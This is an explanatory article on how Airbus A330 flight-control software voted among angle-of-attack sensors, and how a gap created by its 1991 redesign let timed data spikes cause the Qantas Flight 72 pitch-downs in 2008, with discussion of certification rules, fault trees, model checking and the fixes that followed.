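# Flight-control incidents in which fault monitoring passed bad sensor data as valid

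## How an airliner decides that a sensor reading is valid

An airliner's fault monitoring automatically checks sensor data before the flight-control computers act on it. On 7 October 2008, these checks let false angle-of-attack data through on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 cruising over the Indian Ocean, and the aircraft twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing a total of 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false angle-of-attack readings from one sensor on each aircraft.

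### Angle of attack

Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, while pitch is the angle between the aircraft's body and the horizon. An aircraft sinking with its nose level has zero pitch but can have a high angle of attack. Lift increases with angle of attack up to a critical value, beyond which the airflow over the wing breaks up, lift drops and the wing stalls. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. An A330 cruises at an angle of attack of about 2° to 3° and normally stays between 1° and 10° for the whole flight.

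The sensor is a small vane on the side of the forward fuselage. It pivots to line up with the passing air, like a weathercock, and the unit behind it turns the vane's position into an electrical signal.

On an aircraft like the A330, that signal can move the controls. The A330 is fly-by-wire, meaning computers send electrical commands to the control surfaces, most of which have no mechanical link to the cockpit. In normal law, the full set of control rules, the computers provide flight envelope protection, automatically moving the controls to keep the aircraft from stalling or exceeding other limits. If the angle of attack passes a set value, they command the elevators nose-down. After certain faults, the computers revert to alternate law, a reduced set of rules without high-angle-of-attack protection. Further failures bring direct law, in which the surfaces follow the pilot's stick and pedals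 directly.

A false high reading is therefore much more serious than a false low one. It makes the aircraft dive to escape a stall that is not happening, while a false low reading removes a protection that the aircraft probably does not need at that moment. The pilots have little chance of catching the error beforehand, because the A330, like most types, did not show angle of attack in the cockpit.

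### From the vane to the flight-control computer

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) final report on Flight 72, gives an unusually full public account of how such a reading is checked. The A330 on that 2008 flight had three angle-of-attack vanes, one on the left of the fuselage and two on the right. Each vane fed its own air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which computes speed, altitude, angle of attack, attitude and motion and sends them to other systems. All three ADIRUs fed all three primary flight-control computers.

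The ADIRU first compared the two independent electrical signals that each sensor produced for the same vane, and processed them only if they agreed. This check detects an electrical fault in one of the signals but not a bent vane, because both signals then carry the same wrong angle. The ADIRU next corrected for a 25° offset in the vane's measurement and for the position of the flaps and slats.

The ADIRU also ran a built-in test, a set of checks for faults within the unit itself. These covered memory, power supply, the processor's arithmetic and the conversion of analogue signals to digital ones, and most of them ran continuously in flight. The manufacturer estimated that they would detect 93.5% of all failures in the unit and 98.5% of those in the processor module. Such estimates can only cover failures that the analysts had thought to list.

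Before sending many of its values, the ADIRU applied a range check, which rejects or limits a value only if it lies outside fixed bounds. For instance, the ADIRU could not output a groundspeed above 1,000 knots. Range checks take little computation but are very permissive. The output range for angle of attack ran from −40° to +90°, so a reading of 20° would pass even though no A330 cruises at 20°. The ADIRU also applied a stricter test above Mach 0.75 in straight and level flight. It compared angle of attack with pitch attitude, and a difference of 0.6° or more produced a maintenance message but no warning to the crew.

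The ADIRU then packed the value into a 32-bit word. Eight bits named the parameter, two identified the source or destination, nineteen held the value, two carried the status and one was a parity bit. The status bits, which serve as the validity flag, can encode a failure warning, "no computed data", a functional test or normal operation. In flight, the receiving computer accepts only normal operation as valid. That code means the sender has detected no problem with the data, but the data may still be wrong. The parity bit gives even less assurance. The sender sets it so that the word contains an odd number of ones, which lets the receiver detect a bit that flipped on the wire, but not a value that was already wrong when it was sent.

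After the ADIRU's own checks, the flight-control computer made the first outside check on the value. It discarded any value flagged as invalid and compared the three ADIRUs' values 25 times a second. If one value differed from the median of the three by more than a monitoring threshold for longer than the one-second confirmation time, the computer rejected all air data from that ADIRU for the rest of the flight. The rejection itself produced no caution message for the pilots.

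### Two degrees, two degrees and twenty

Suppose the three sensors read 2°, 2° and 20° in cruise. The median is 2°, so the bad sensor does not affect a computer that flies on the median. The median would still be 2° if the bad sensor read 50° or 90°.

Averaging lets a fraction of every sensor's error into the result. If three sensors read 2°, 2° and 20°, the mean is 8°, and it rises to 18° if the bad sensor climbs to 50°. One compromise in industrial use gives the median half the weight and the other two values a quarter each, which yields 6.5° for the original readings. Averaging does smooth out the small differences that good sensors always show, and it avoids little jumps when a different sensor becomes the middle one.

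The median also helps to identify the faulty sensor. The three readings differ from it by 0°, 0° and 18°, so with a threshold of, for example, 5°, only the third sensor is suspect. Engineers call this process of comparing and rejecting readings "voting".

For most parameters, the A330 used the median. Angle of attack was an exception because two of the three vanes sat close together on the right side. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both can be off by a similar amount, and the median would then come from one of them even if the left vane was more accurate. Airbus therefore had the computers average sensors 1 and 2, one from each side. A single bad reading can still shift an average. If the sensor reading 20° in the example is number 1, the average is 11°, which is above the normal range. Airbus added further safeguards to keep such values out, but a gap in them allowed the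 pitch-downs on Flight 72.

If two sensors give the same wrong reading, the three values might be 20°, 20° and 2°, with 2° being correct. The median is 20°, so the correct sensor differs from it by 18°, and after one second the computer rejects the only correct sensor on the aircraft. The average of the remaining two is also 20°, so the choice between median and average no longer matters. Voting measures agreement between sensors, which is good evidence only if they fail independently.

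Only some double faults make the vote wrong. If three sensors read 20°, 2° and −15° and only the 2° reading is correct, the median is still right. The ATSB noted that for the A330's vote to go wrong, the two bad values had to stay similar throughout. Unrelated faults seldom produce such values, but a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several redundant sensors or computers wrong together, easily can. For example, ice can freeze two vanes at the same angle.

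Airbus engineers Goupil, Dayre and Brot addressed this problem in *From theory to flight tests*, using a case based on recorded flight data in which two of three airspeed measurements run away at the same moment. Ordinary voting would have selected a wrong speed. They added two "virtual sensors", airspeed estimates that do not fail in the same ways as the physical sensors, and weighted each physical sensor by how well it matched the estimates. After a slight transient, the system settled on the one good sensor. When the other two recovered about a minute and a half later, it automatically began using them again, whereas the A330 rejects a sensor for the rest of the flight.

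### Why the computer waits

Working sensors routinely give different readings because they sit in different places in the airflow, and gusts and sideslip affect them unequally. A monitor's threshold has to allow for these differences, or it will eventually reject a working sensor, but a threshold that is too loose will let a faulty sensor pass.

A false alarm removes a good sensor, which leaves fewer to vote with. Losing enough of them can push the aircraft into alternate law, where the stall protection is gone. Goupil and colleagues write that monitors in Airbus flight-control computers must raise false alarms less often than the computer itself fails, and that the probability of a fault occurring and going undetected must be below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. That probability is the fault's rate multiplied by the chance that the monitor misses it. If a certain fault occurs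 once in 100,000 hours, the monitor must miss fewer than one in 10,000 such faults.

Designers ease the conflict by setting a confirmation time, which is how long a disagreement must last before the computer acts on it. If a healthy sensor randomly exceeds the threshold in one sample out of a hundred, a monitor that checks 25 samples a second and acts on a single bad one will reject the sensor after about four seconds on average. A monitor that requires a full second of disagreement would need about 25 bad samples in a row, and the chance of that is 1 in 10⁵⁰ if the samples are independent. The real gain is much smaller because a disturbance such as a gust lasts for many samples. Confirmation time still helps because most disagreements between healthy sensors are brief, while most hardware faults persist.

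The A330 applied the same idea to the protection itself. Above 500 feet, the computers commanded the nose down as soon as the angle of attack they were using passed the limit. Below 500 feet, where an unwanted dive is hardest to survive, the value had to stay over the limit for two seconds. A single sensor stuck at a false high value would have been excluded from the vote after one second, before it could trigger the command.

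While the monitor waits to confirm a fault, the bad value keeps arriving. This hardly matters for a computer that uses the median, because the outlier has no influence, even in the first sample. A computer that uses an average needs something else to use in the meantime. The monitor can also miss data spikes, which are brief false values in an otherwise correct stream of data. If each spike ends within the one-second confirmation period, the monitor never confirms a fault, however many spikes there are.

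### How rare is rare enough

No set of checks catches everything, so certification asks how bad each failure would be and how often it may happen. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts "failure conditions" by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. These are the three classes that matter most here:

| Class | Effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
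|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew; possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The European guidance behind the A330's certification in 1993 used the same limits. A330s and the closely related A340s flew 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009. Over that many hours, a hazardous condition that occurred as often as its limit allowed would be expected about three times, and a catastrophic one would have about a 3% chance of occurring even once.

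A second rule for catastrophic conditions is that no single failure may cause one, whatever its probability. The FAA counts any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, because even a slight dependence between sensors can make double failures far more likely. Suppose each of three sensors fails undetected at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The chance that any two fail independently in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the strictest limit. But if one failure in a thousand also causes a second sensor to fail, double failures occur at about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, thirty times that limit. The case for redundancy therefore depends on the fraction of failures that spread to a second sensor, which is much harder to measure than the failure rate of a single sensor.

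The failure rates come largely from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works from the bottom up. For each part, analysts record what it does, how it can fail, what each failure does to the system and, often, how frequent the failure is. An entry for a vane might record that the vane sticks and its angle freezes, that the other two sensors disagree with it once the aircraft manoeuvres, and that the comparison in the flight-control computer catches the fault. Other analysts work from the top down, using a functional hazard assessment to list what could go wrong with each function and assign each failure a severity class, and then a fault tree to trace each bad outcome back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

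For the A330, Airbus considered the possibility that a false high angle of attack would cause a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. It classed this outcome as hazardous but applied the stricter probability target of 10⁻⁹. According to the ATSB, the company's safety assessment of the final design contained one scenario that could cause this outcome, in which two ADIRUs sent wrong angles of attack at the same time. Airbus calculated the probability of this scenario from the ADIRU manufacturers' FMEAs and found it below the target.

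## 1988–1992: the A330's angle-of-attack filter and the gap its redesign left

Airbus developed the A330 alongside the four-engined A340, with most systems in common, and applied for certification of both in June 1988. The smaller A320, certified that year, was the first airliner with an electrical flight-control system that had full authority over the control surfaces. Airbus wanted to reuse as much of the A320's architecture as it could on the new aircraft, for commonality and to save design effort. The preliminary algorithm for processing angle of attack on the new aircraft was the same as the A320's.

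### A test flight in December 1991

According to the ATSB, Airbus set two requirements for this algorithm beyond the general safety objectives. Both channels of every flight-control computer had to receive the angle of attack from all three ADIRUs, and the aircraft had to behave acceptably if one of the three values ran away (kept rising or falling). The two channels in each computer have separate hardware. One calculates the commands, and the other repeats the calculation and compares the results. Different teams wrote the software for each channel, so the two were less likely to contain the same coding error. But both teams worked from the same specification, so a mistake in it could reach both channels of all three computers.

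Airbus worked hard to find such mistakes early. Its engineers wrote the functional requirements in a formal graphic language, from which they could generate simulation code automatically. Before they built any hardware, they could run the complete flight-control system on a simulator with several hundred inputs and inject any values they liked. They also held peer reviews and completed a preliminary safety assessment in June 1991. None of the work before flight testing gave them a reason to change the algorithm.

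During an A340 test flight in December 1991, angle-of-attack sensors 2 and 3, on the right side of the fuselage, were temporarily wrong while sensor 1, on the left, was correct. The algorithm rejected the air data from ADIRU 1, the only unit with a correct angle of attack.

Sideslip can produce this kind of error because the two right-hand sensors sit close together. Suppose the true angle is 3°, sensor 1 reads 3°, and sensors 2 and 3 both read 9°. The median is 9°, so sensor 1 differs from it by 6°. If the monitoring threshold is 5°, the system rejects sensor 1, the only correct one, once the confirmation time runs out.

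In this sideslip, the median would be wrong by 6°. The A330 instead used the average of sensors 1 and 2, which gives a reading of 6° and is wrong by only 3°. Sensor 1 can still be outvoted, because the vote compares all three sensors.

### The algorithm after the redesign

Airbus responded by redesigning the algorithm. It added the memorisation period and made several other changes. In the final version, the computer calculated its commands from a single working value for angle of attack, which it obtained as follows:

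1. Every 40 milliseconds, the computer read the angle of attack from each ADIRU and discarded any value flagged as invalid.
2. It took the vote among the three values, rejecting an ADIRU's air data if the disagreement with the median lasted more than one second without a break.
3. In normal operation, it used the average of sensors 1 and 2 as the working value.
4. It limited how fast this value could change. The ATSB explained in a March 2009 interim report that the limit kept brief anomalies, such as those from turbulence, from causing rapid changes.
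5. If sensor 1 or sensor 2 differed from the median by more than the threshold, the computer kept the last valid working value and used it for 1.2 seconds. It disregarded the current readings of both sensors when setting the working value during this time, but the check in step 2 continued.
6. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, it used the average of the current readings of sensors 1 and 2 for one sample, without the rate limit and without comparing them with the median. It then went back to step 3. If it had rejected sensor 1 or 2 in the meantime, sensor 3 took the rejected sensor's place in the average.

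In the sideslip example, the right-hand sensors pull the median to 9°, which makes sensor 1 suspect, so the computer keeps the working value at 3°. If the disturbance passes within a second, sensor 1 stays in use and the false angle never affects the controls. If it lasts longer, the new algorithm still rejects sensor 1, and the computer then uses the false 9°.

Airbus had little room to adjust the length of the memorisation period. The period had to be longer than the one-second confirmation time, or a permanently failed sensor would still be part of the average when the computer returned to current readings. But Airbus told the ATSB that 1.2 seconds was the longest the aircraft could use a memorised angle of attack in dynamic manoeuvres. If the true angle were rising by 5° a second, a memorised value would be 6° too low after 1.2 seconds and 15° too low after three. The stall protection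 would then respond too late, or not at all.

Consecutive memorisation periods would have caused the same problem, since a sensor with repeated faults could have kept the computer on one old value indefinitely. Airbus therefore designed the algorithm so that it had to obtain a current value, which step 6 supplied, before starting a second period. Airbus probably left out a rate limit for a similar reason, since the true angle may have changed considerably in 1.2 seconds and the working value would need to catch up at once.

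Comparing this one sample with the median would have exposed a false reading, but the algorithm had no suitable way to respond. It could reject a sensor only after a full second of disagreement. Its other response was to memorise the previous value, and it could not do this again until it had accepted a new value.

### Four kinds of false reading

The following cases all start in cruise with a true angle of attack of 2°, and only sensor 1 goes wrong. Sample 0 is the first reading beyond the monitoring threshold, which is again 5° for illustration. The one-second confirmation time lasts 25 samples and the memorisation period lasts 30.

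In a lasting step, sensor 1 jumps to 20° and stays there. At sample 0, the computer starts using the memorised 2°. By sample 25, the disagreement has lasted one second, and the computer rejects ADIRU 1 immediately afterwards. When the memorisation period ends at sample 30, the computer averages sensors 2 and 3, which both read 2°. The false reading has no effect, but the computer rejects ADIRU 1 only about 0.2 seconds before it needs current data again. A step too small to cross the threshold would remain in the average at half its size, so an error of 4° would shift the working value by 2°. The ATSB describes the effect of such a step as constant but very minor.

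In a runaway, sensor 1 climbs steadily from 2° and becomes suspect when it passes 7°. By then the average has risen to about 4.5°, and the computer memorises roughly that value. Because sensor 1 keeps climbing, the disagreement continues and the computer rejects ADIRU 1 after a second. At sample 30, the working value returns to 2°, the average of sensors 2 and 3. The aircraft has flown briefly on an angle about 2.5° too high, which is still within the normal range. A runaway is the only fault specifically named in Airbus's requirements for the algorithm.

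A single spike takes sensor 1 to 50° for 0.4 seconds, from sample 0 to sample 9. The spike is too short for the computer to reject the ADIRU, and it ends before the memorisation period does. At sample 30, sensors 1 and 2 both read 2°, so their average is also 2°. Further spikes that end before sample 30 have no effect, because the computer is not using current readings, and they do not restart the memorisation period. A spike that begins after the computer has returned to normal operation triggers a new memorisation period, and the computer filters it out in the same way.

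**Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.** Sensor 1 has the same 0.4-second spike, followed by another that is still present when the memorisation period ends:

| Sample | Time (seconds) | Sensor 1 | Working value | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50° | 2° | The first spike starts the memorisation period and the one-second count |
| 10 | 0.40 | 2° | 2° | The first spike ends, and so does the count |
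| 26 | 1.04 | 50° | 2° | The second spike starts a new count |
| 30 | 1.20 | 50° | 26° | The memorisation period ends, and the computer accepts the current average |
| 31–35 | 1.24–1.40 | 50° | 26° | Normal averaging resumes with the spike still present |
| 36 onwards | 1.44 onwards | 2° | Falls gradually to 2° | The second spike ends, but the rate limit slows the return |

At sample 30, the second spike has lasted only 0.16 seconds, far too short for the one-second check to reject the ADIRU. The memorised value has expired, and neither the rate limit nor the comparison with the median applies to this sample. The working value jumps from 2° to 26° in a single step.

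The rate limit normally slows the entry of a false value, but once that value has entered, the limit slows the return to the correct one. A nose-down command can therefore outlast the spike that caused it.

As a further safeguard, the computers reverted to alternate law, which has no high-angle-of-attack protection, if the working value went outside the range from −10° to +30°. With sensor 2 reading 2°, sensor 1 would have had to exceed 58° to push the average past 30°, so a 50° spike left the protection active.

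The first spike had to last less than a second, and the second had to be present when the memorisation period ended, but they did not have to start exactly 1.2 seconds apart. In this example, the second could begin at any time from the end of the first, at about sample 10, up to sample 30. The fault also had to affect sensor 1 or sensor 2, because spikes from sensor 3 alone could not enter the average while the other two sensors were in use.

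How likely this was depended on how often a faulty unit produced spikes. A sensor that spikes only once in a flight cannot produce the pattern. If a unit sends a 0.4-second spike at a random moment about once every 20 seconds, its reading is false 2% of the time, so roughly one memorisation period in 50 would end on a false reading. ADIRU 1 on Flight 72 sent repeated spikes of this kind, two of which led to the pitch-downs.

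The ATSB found that the A320 would not have had this problem to any significant degree, because its algorithm had no memorisation period. Airbus had therefore introduced the gap while correcting the fault from the December 1991 test flight.

With hindsight, the ATSB identified several features that would have prevented the problem or reduced its effect. Rate limiting each sensor's reading, as well as the average, would have turned a sudden 50° spike into a gradual rise. A range check with a limit of 30°, for instance, would have stopped a 50° spike but not a 20° one. The computers could also have compared angle of attack with pitch attitude, as the ADIRU did in cruise to generate maintenance messages. Each extra check would have used processing capacity and risked introducing new design errors. The ATSB accepted that designers need an identified reason to add a check, and Airbus had not identified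 this problem.

### The safety assessment of November 1992

Airbus ran further simulations, tests and safety analysis on the redesigned algorithm. It completed the flight-control system's final safety assessment, a document of more than 2,000 pages, in November 1992, a month before the first A340 received its certificate.

For angle of attack, it listed four types of failure condition. First, the computers might lose the information or wrongly detect a failure. Second, they might lose redundancy because the air data from two ADIRUs was off, or wrongly detect such a loss. Third, they might use a value that was too high, and fourth, one that was too low. Airbus identified three possible consequences of using too high a value, including a nose-down elevator command that the crew could not counteract.

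Airbus's engineers judged a pitch-down caused by one faulty ADIRU to be hazardous rather than catastrophic, so it would not in itself have broken the rule that no single failure may have a catastrophic effect.

In the assessment, only simultaneous errors from two ADIRUs could cause the pitch-down. Airbus had identified this cause before the redesign, for the A320's algorithm, and included it in the preliminary A330/A340 assessment. It reported finding no others when it evaluated the new algorithm in 1991 and 1992. Its engineers had considered faults in a single ADIRU, including runaways and spikes, and concluded that the algorithm could handle any of them. The ATSB (2011) later found that they had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes.

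When a fault in a single ADIRU is enough to cause a pitch-down, the risk can exceed Airbus's target of less than one in a billion per flight hour even if the fault is extremely rare. Suppose each of two independent ADIRUs sends a wrong angle of attack undetected once in 100,000 flight hours. The chance that both do so in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, well within the target. Now suppose that a single unit develops a repeated-spike fault once in 10 million hours, a hundredth as often as the fault in the first case, and that one in ten of these faults produces a pair of spikes with the wrong timing. That would cause one pitch-down in 100 million hours, ten times the target rate.

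## 2008–2012: why development missed the fault, and what was changed

Two unlisted faults combined on Flight 72. An ADIRU sent repeated spikes flagged as valid, and the flight-control computers accepted any spike present when a memorisation period ended. The ATSB investigated for three years and devoted much of its final report to why Airbus had not found the second fault in 1991 and 1992, but nearly twenty years later it could not establish how thoroughly the engineers had looked.

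### Working up from the parts

For the bottom-up part of its assessment, Airbus relied on its own experience and on the ADIRU supplier's FMEA. The supplier issued the FMEA in September 1992, two months before Airbus finished its flight-control assessment. The supplier's analysts took component failure rates from a US military handbook and considered one hardware failure at a time. None of the failures they listed led to frequent spikes. After the accident, the manufacturer rechecked the FMEA for failures that might explain the spikes and found none.

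Airbus had also asked the supplier for the rates of ten kinds of failure, such as a frozen or drifting value, for each of 53 outputs. One kind was "indeterminate output", in which the output could have any value. For angle of attack, the supplier estimated that this would happen without the unit detecting it 0.11 times per million flight hours. The spike fault has occurred three times in 128 million hours of unit operation, or about 0.02 times per million, which is below the estimate.

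The estimate still did not help, because it included no information about timing. The same rate could apply to a reading that jumps once and stays wrong, which the A330's algorithm handled well, or to one that jumps back and forth for half an hour. The supplier's document did not discuss frequent or intermittent spikes.

Airbus knew that angle-of-attack spikes could occur on many flights, but it had seen very few on any single flight. Neither the ADIRU's manufacturer nor the maker of another model had seen a unit send many spikes. The ATSB thought that Airbus would probably have examined spike patterns more closely if either the FMEA or past experience had shown that frequent spikes were a realistic possibility.

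### Working down from the pitch-down

Airbus's top-down search started from the right outcome, the pitch-down, but found only the case of two faulty ADIRUs. The ATSB could not determine why the search missed the fault, but it described a general weakness of fault trees. Published guidance explained in detail how to draw a tree and calculate its probabilities, but very little of it explained how to identify the branches. Different engineers often drew substantially different trees for the same system. Reviewers may not catch a missing branch, because omissions are harder to notice than other errors. The investigators found much research on the mistakes of pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, but very little on those of design engineers and safety analysts.

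Airbus had assumed that the algorithm could withstand any fault in a single ADIRU, but the ATSB found no evidence that anyone had written this assumption into the specification or the safety assessment. The ATSB doubted that writing it down would have changed much, because the engineers had already considered the single-unit faults they knew about.

Testing also missed the fault. Airbus tested the redesigned algorithm on the sideslip case that had prompted the redesign, and repeated earlier tests to check that the change had not broken anything else. Such tests confirm that a system meets its requirements and handles known faults. The engineers would have tested two spikes 1.2 seconds apart only if they had already suspected a problem.

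Regulators were unlikely to catch the fault. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told the ATSB that a certifying authority would not normally look closely at this kind of change and would generally see only the final design.

Airbus's main defence was that nobody can test every combination of inputs to a system this complex. That is true of the whole flight-control system, which had several hundred inputs, but the defence is weaker for one small algorithm with three angle-of-attack readings.

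### What 28 million flight hours can prove

By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown 28 million hours with one accident of this kind, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The certification limit for a hazardous condition was 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the aircraft met it even with the gap in their software. The ATSB agreed that "hazardous" was the right class because a worse outcome was very unlikely. The elevator movement on Flight 72 was close to the largest that the protections could command, and the protections had less effect, or none, near the ground.

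However, a single event is weak evidence for a rate. If such events occur independently, one in 28 million hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or from a hundredth of the limit to twice the limit. The observed rate was also 36 times Airbus's own stricter target of 10⁻⁹.

Even 28 million hours without an event would not have shown that the rate was within the limit for a hazardous condition. After *n* hours without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. For 28 million hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, slightly above the limit. Airbus would have needed three billion hours without an event to show that it met its own target.

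The risk also varied between aircraft. At the end of 2008, only about 44% of A330s and A340s carried this model of ADIRU, the LTN-101. Two of the three spike events involved the same unit, number 4167, although the manufacturer had built more than 8,000. If every unit had been equally likely to fail, the chance of any unit appearing twice among three events would have been about 1 in 2,700. The ATSB concluded that a small number of units probably had a marginal hardware weakness. An aircraft carrying one of them faced a much higher risk than the fleet average.

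A good service record is therefore mainly evidence about faults that have already occurred often enough to test the design. It can give a rough upper limit on the rate of an unlisted fault, but only for the equipment the fleet has used and the conditions it has flown in.

### The warning in September 2006

Unit 4167 was ADIRU 1 on Flight 72, and it had failed in the same way two years before the accident, on the same aircraft. On 12 September 2006, Qantas Flight 68 was cruising at 41,000 feet from Hong Kong to Perth when false stall and overspeed warnings began. Fault messages changed too quickly for the crew to read. After about 30 minutes, they noticed a weak, intermittent fault light for the air data part of ADIRU 1 and switched that part off, which stopped the warnings.

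The false stall warnings imply that the unit was sending angle-of-attack spikes, yet the crew reported no effect on the flight controls. The algorithm had apparently filtered out every spike, or at least every one that could have caused a pitch-down, so there was no sign of its weakness.

Maintenance staff realigned the unit, ran the prescribed tests, found no fault and returned the aircraft to service. Restarting an affected unit clears the spike fault, so a test on the ground was unlikely to find it. The event also looked fairly ordinary, because Qantas's A330s had 116 other events with ADIRU fault messages between 2003 and 2008, about one every 2,700 flight hours, and losing one of the three units does not normally affect a flight.

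The industry's record-keeping made a pattern harder to see. Manufacturers generally heard about a problem only when an operator sent them the unit. Operators' databases usually recorded the aircraft and the type of equipment but not the individual unit, so a unit's history was hard to follow if it moved to another aircraft. The ATSB recommended better records but did not think they would have prevented the accident, because unit 4167's earlier faults were neither frequent nor unusual enough to prompt an investigation. That seems fair, since following up the one clue, the false stall warnings, would have meant investigating a unit that had just passed its tests.

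### Trying every pattern of spikes

The ATSB believed engineers could probably have found the gap by systematically examining all types of input in each of the algorithm's modes, especially at the transitions between modes. It acknowledged that this would be difficult for a whole flight-control system, but considered it more justifiable for a small change or a safety-critical function.

A toy model, much simpler than the real software, can test this view. Sensors 2 and 3 are always right, and sensor 1 can be right or wrong at each sample, in any pattern. In the model, a single faulty sensor must never make the working value wrong.

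A memorisation period and the sample that follows it span 31 samples. With two possibilities at each sample, there are 2³¹ sequences, or about 2.1 billion. Running them one by one would be slow, but most of that work is unnecessary. The algorithm's next step depends only on what it has stored:

- the memorisation timer, which is off or at one of 30 samples (31 settings)
- the count of consecutive wrong samples, from 0 to 25, or the fact that the computer has rejected the sensor (27 settings)
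- whether the working value is right or wrong (2 settings).

This gives at most 31 × 27 × 2 = 1,674 states. A model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, starts in normal operation and tries both a right and a wrong reading. It repeats this from each new state, skipping any it has already visited. With two readings to try from each state, it needs at most 3,348 steps, which a computer from 1992 could have completed in seconds. It would find a sequence that breaks the rule: a wrong reading at sample 0, right readings at samples 1 to 29, and another wrong reading at sample 30.

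The model checker is almost unnecessary here. A sequence breaks the rule if its first and last samples are wrong, unless a long unbroken run of wrong samples in between causes the sensor to be rejected. About 537 million sequences meet this condition, a quarter of the total. An engineer who tossed a coin to decide whether each sample was right or wrong would expect to find the gap within about four attempts. Two separate 0.4-second spikes, placed at random in a ten-second test, would expose it about 8% of the time.

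Despite the large number of possible inputs, a modest number of random tests with repeated spikes would probably have revealed this gap, but the engineers had no particular reason to run them.

The ATSB was less optimistic about automated tools. In the projects it reviewed, analysts added known failure modes to a model of the system and used software to work out the consequences. Those projects had mostly dealt with simple, permanent faults, and the investigators thought they would probably have missed a fault made up of two errors a specific time apart. The toy model avoids this limitation because its input is unrestricted, so nobody has to list the fault in advance. It would have missed the gap if its input had been limited to a runaway or a single spike.

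The toy model also gives a reason to disagree with the ATSB about Airbus's unwritten assumption that the algorithm can withstand any fault in a single ADIRU. Writing the assumption down may not help a reviewer who already believes it, but a model checker needs almost exactly that rule and would have returned a counterexample.

The computation this method requires grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed. The ADIRU sent angle of attack as a 13-bit number, which has 8,192 possible values. Storing the actual working value, instead of only whether it is right or wrong, raises the toy model's maximum from 1,674 states to about 7 million. Separate counts for all three sensors raise it to about 5 billion. Engineers can reduce the number of states by grouping values that the algorithm treats alike, but a model of the whole aircraft would still be too large to check. If just 200 of the flight-control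 system's inputs could each be either right or wrong, there would be about 10⁶⁰ combinations at every sample, before counting any stored values or the aircraft's own motion.

### Proofs about real voters

Engineers have applied these methods to real flight-control designs. *Model Checking Flight Control Systems* (Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues) describes Airbus's experiments with model checking and ways to extend its industrial use at the design stage. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (Brat, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) analyses a control system of realistic size for a commercial aircraft. The work took several person-months, and the researchers had to divide the system into parts to make the analysis manageable.

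What engineers choose to prove about software matters as much as the tool they use. *Generating Property-Directed Potential Invariants By Backward Analysis* (2013) cites a successful check that the Airbus A380's flight-control code was free of run-time errors such as division by zero. The A330's software could have passed the same check with the gap in place, because it ran as its designers had specified. Proving that a design behaves correctly was harder and needed expert help even for common avionics designs. The paper's test cases included an industrial voter for three sensors.

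Someone must also translate the requirements into logic. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) reports that this was one of the main difficulties Backes and colleagues had when they verified a flight-control system with four redundant channels. The paper also mentions a landing-gear sensor voter that other researchers had verified by model checking.

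*A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (AP, Babu and John, 2025) describes a sensor voter that closely resembles the A330's algorithm and was built together with a proof that it meets its requirements. The researchers used Rocq, a program that checks each step of a proof, because theorem proving handles very large numbers of states better than other formal methods. Like the A330's algorithm, their voter keeps its previous output when the sensor in use has a brief fault, and limits how old that output may become. Unlike the A330's algorithm, it accepts a current reading from that sensor only if it has identified no fault in it. It also sends the output's age and validity status to the controller.

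The proof assumes a limit on how many sensors can be faulty at once, but makes no assumption about when brief faults occur. With three sensors and at most one faulty at a time, it therefore covers any pattern of repeated spikes from one unit. It would not cover the December 1991 sideslip, when two sensors were wrong at the same time.

AP and colleagues also proved a limit on all voters of this kind. Suppose a working sensor may be wrong by up to 1° in either direction. Two working sensors can then differ by 2°, so the voter has to tolerate that difference. If two sensors read 1° too high and the third reads 3° too high, the voter cannot tell that the third is faulty.

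### The repairs

Airbus issued a procedure for A330 crews on 15 October 2008, eight days after the accident. The failing ADIRU had flagged its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, as invalid, but not its air data. The procedure therefore required crews to switch off a unit's air data as well if the cockpit displays showed an inertial fault. EASA made the procedure mandatory in November.

On 27 December 2008, a different unit on a different A330 failed in the same way as the one on Flight 72. It was ADIRU 1 on Qantas Flight 71 from Perth to Singapore. The crew followed the procedure and switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds. In that time, the flight recorder captured two spikes in altitude and two in air temperature, but none in angle of attack. On Flight 72, the first pitch-down had come two minutes after the spikes began. The unit on Flight 71 kept transmitting inertial data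 even though the crew had switched that part off too, so Airbus added another step to the procedure in January 2009.

The permanent fix removed the memorisation period. The new algorithm still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it adds checks on whether the three sensors agree and monitors each reading for oscillation. If it detects a problem, the computer rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight, so repeated short spikes can now lead to rejection. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version of the new software by November 2009. EASA certified the later versions for all but one A330/A340 model during 2011, and Airbus expected approval for the last model in February 2012.

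Airbus also reviewed how the A330 and A340 processed every other value from the ADIRUs. It varied the size, length and frequency of the spikes and considered other patterns of bad data. It found weaknesses in the handling of several values, but none was significant, and each mattered only if one of the three ADIRUs was already unavailable. The review is the best practical evidence for the ATSB's view that a systematic examination would have found the fault, although by then the engineers knew what kind of fault to look for.

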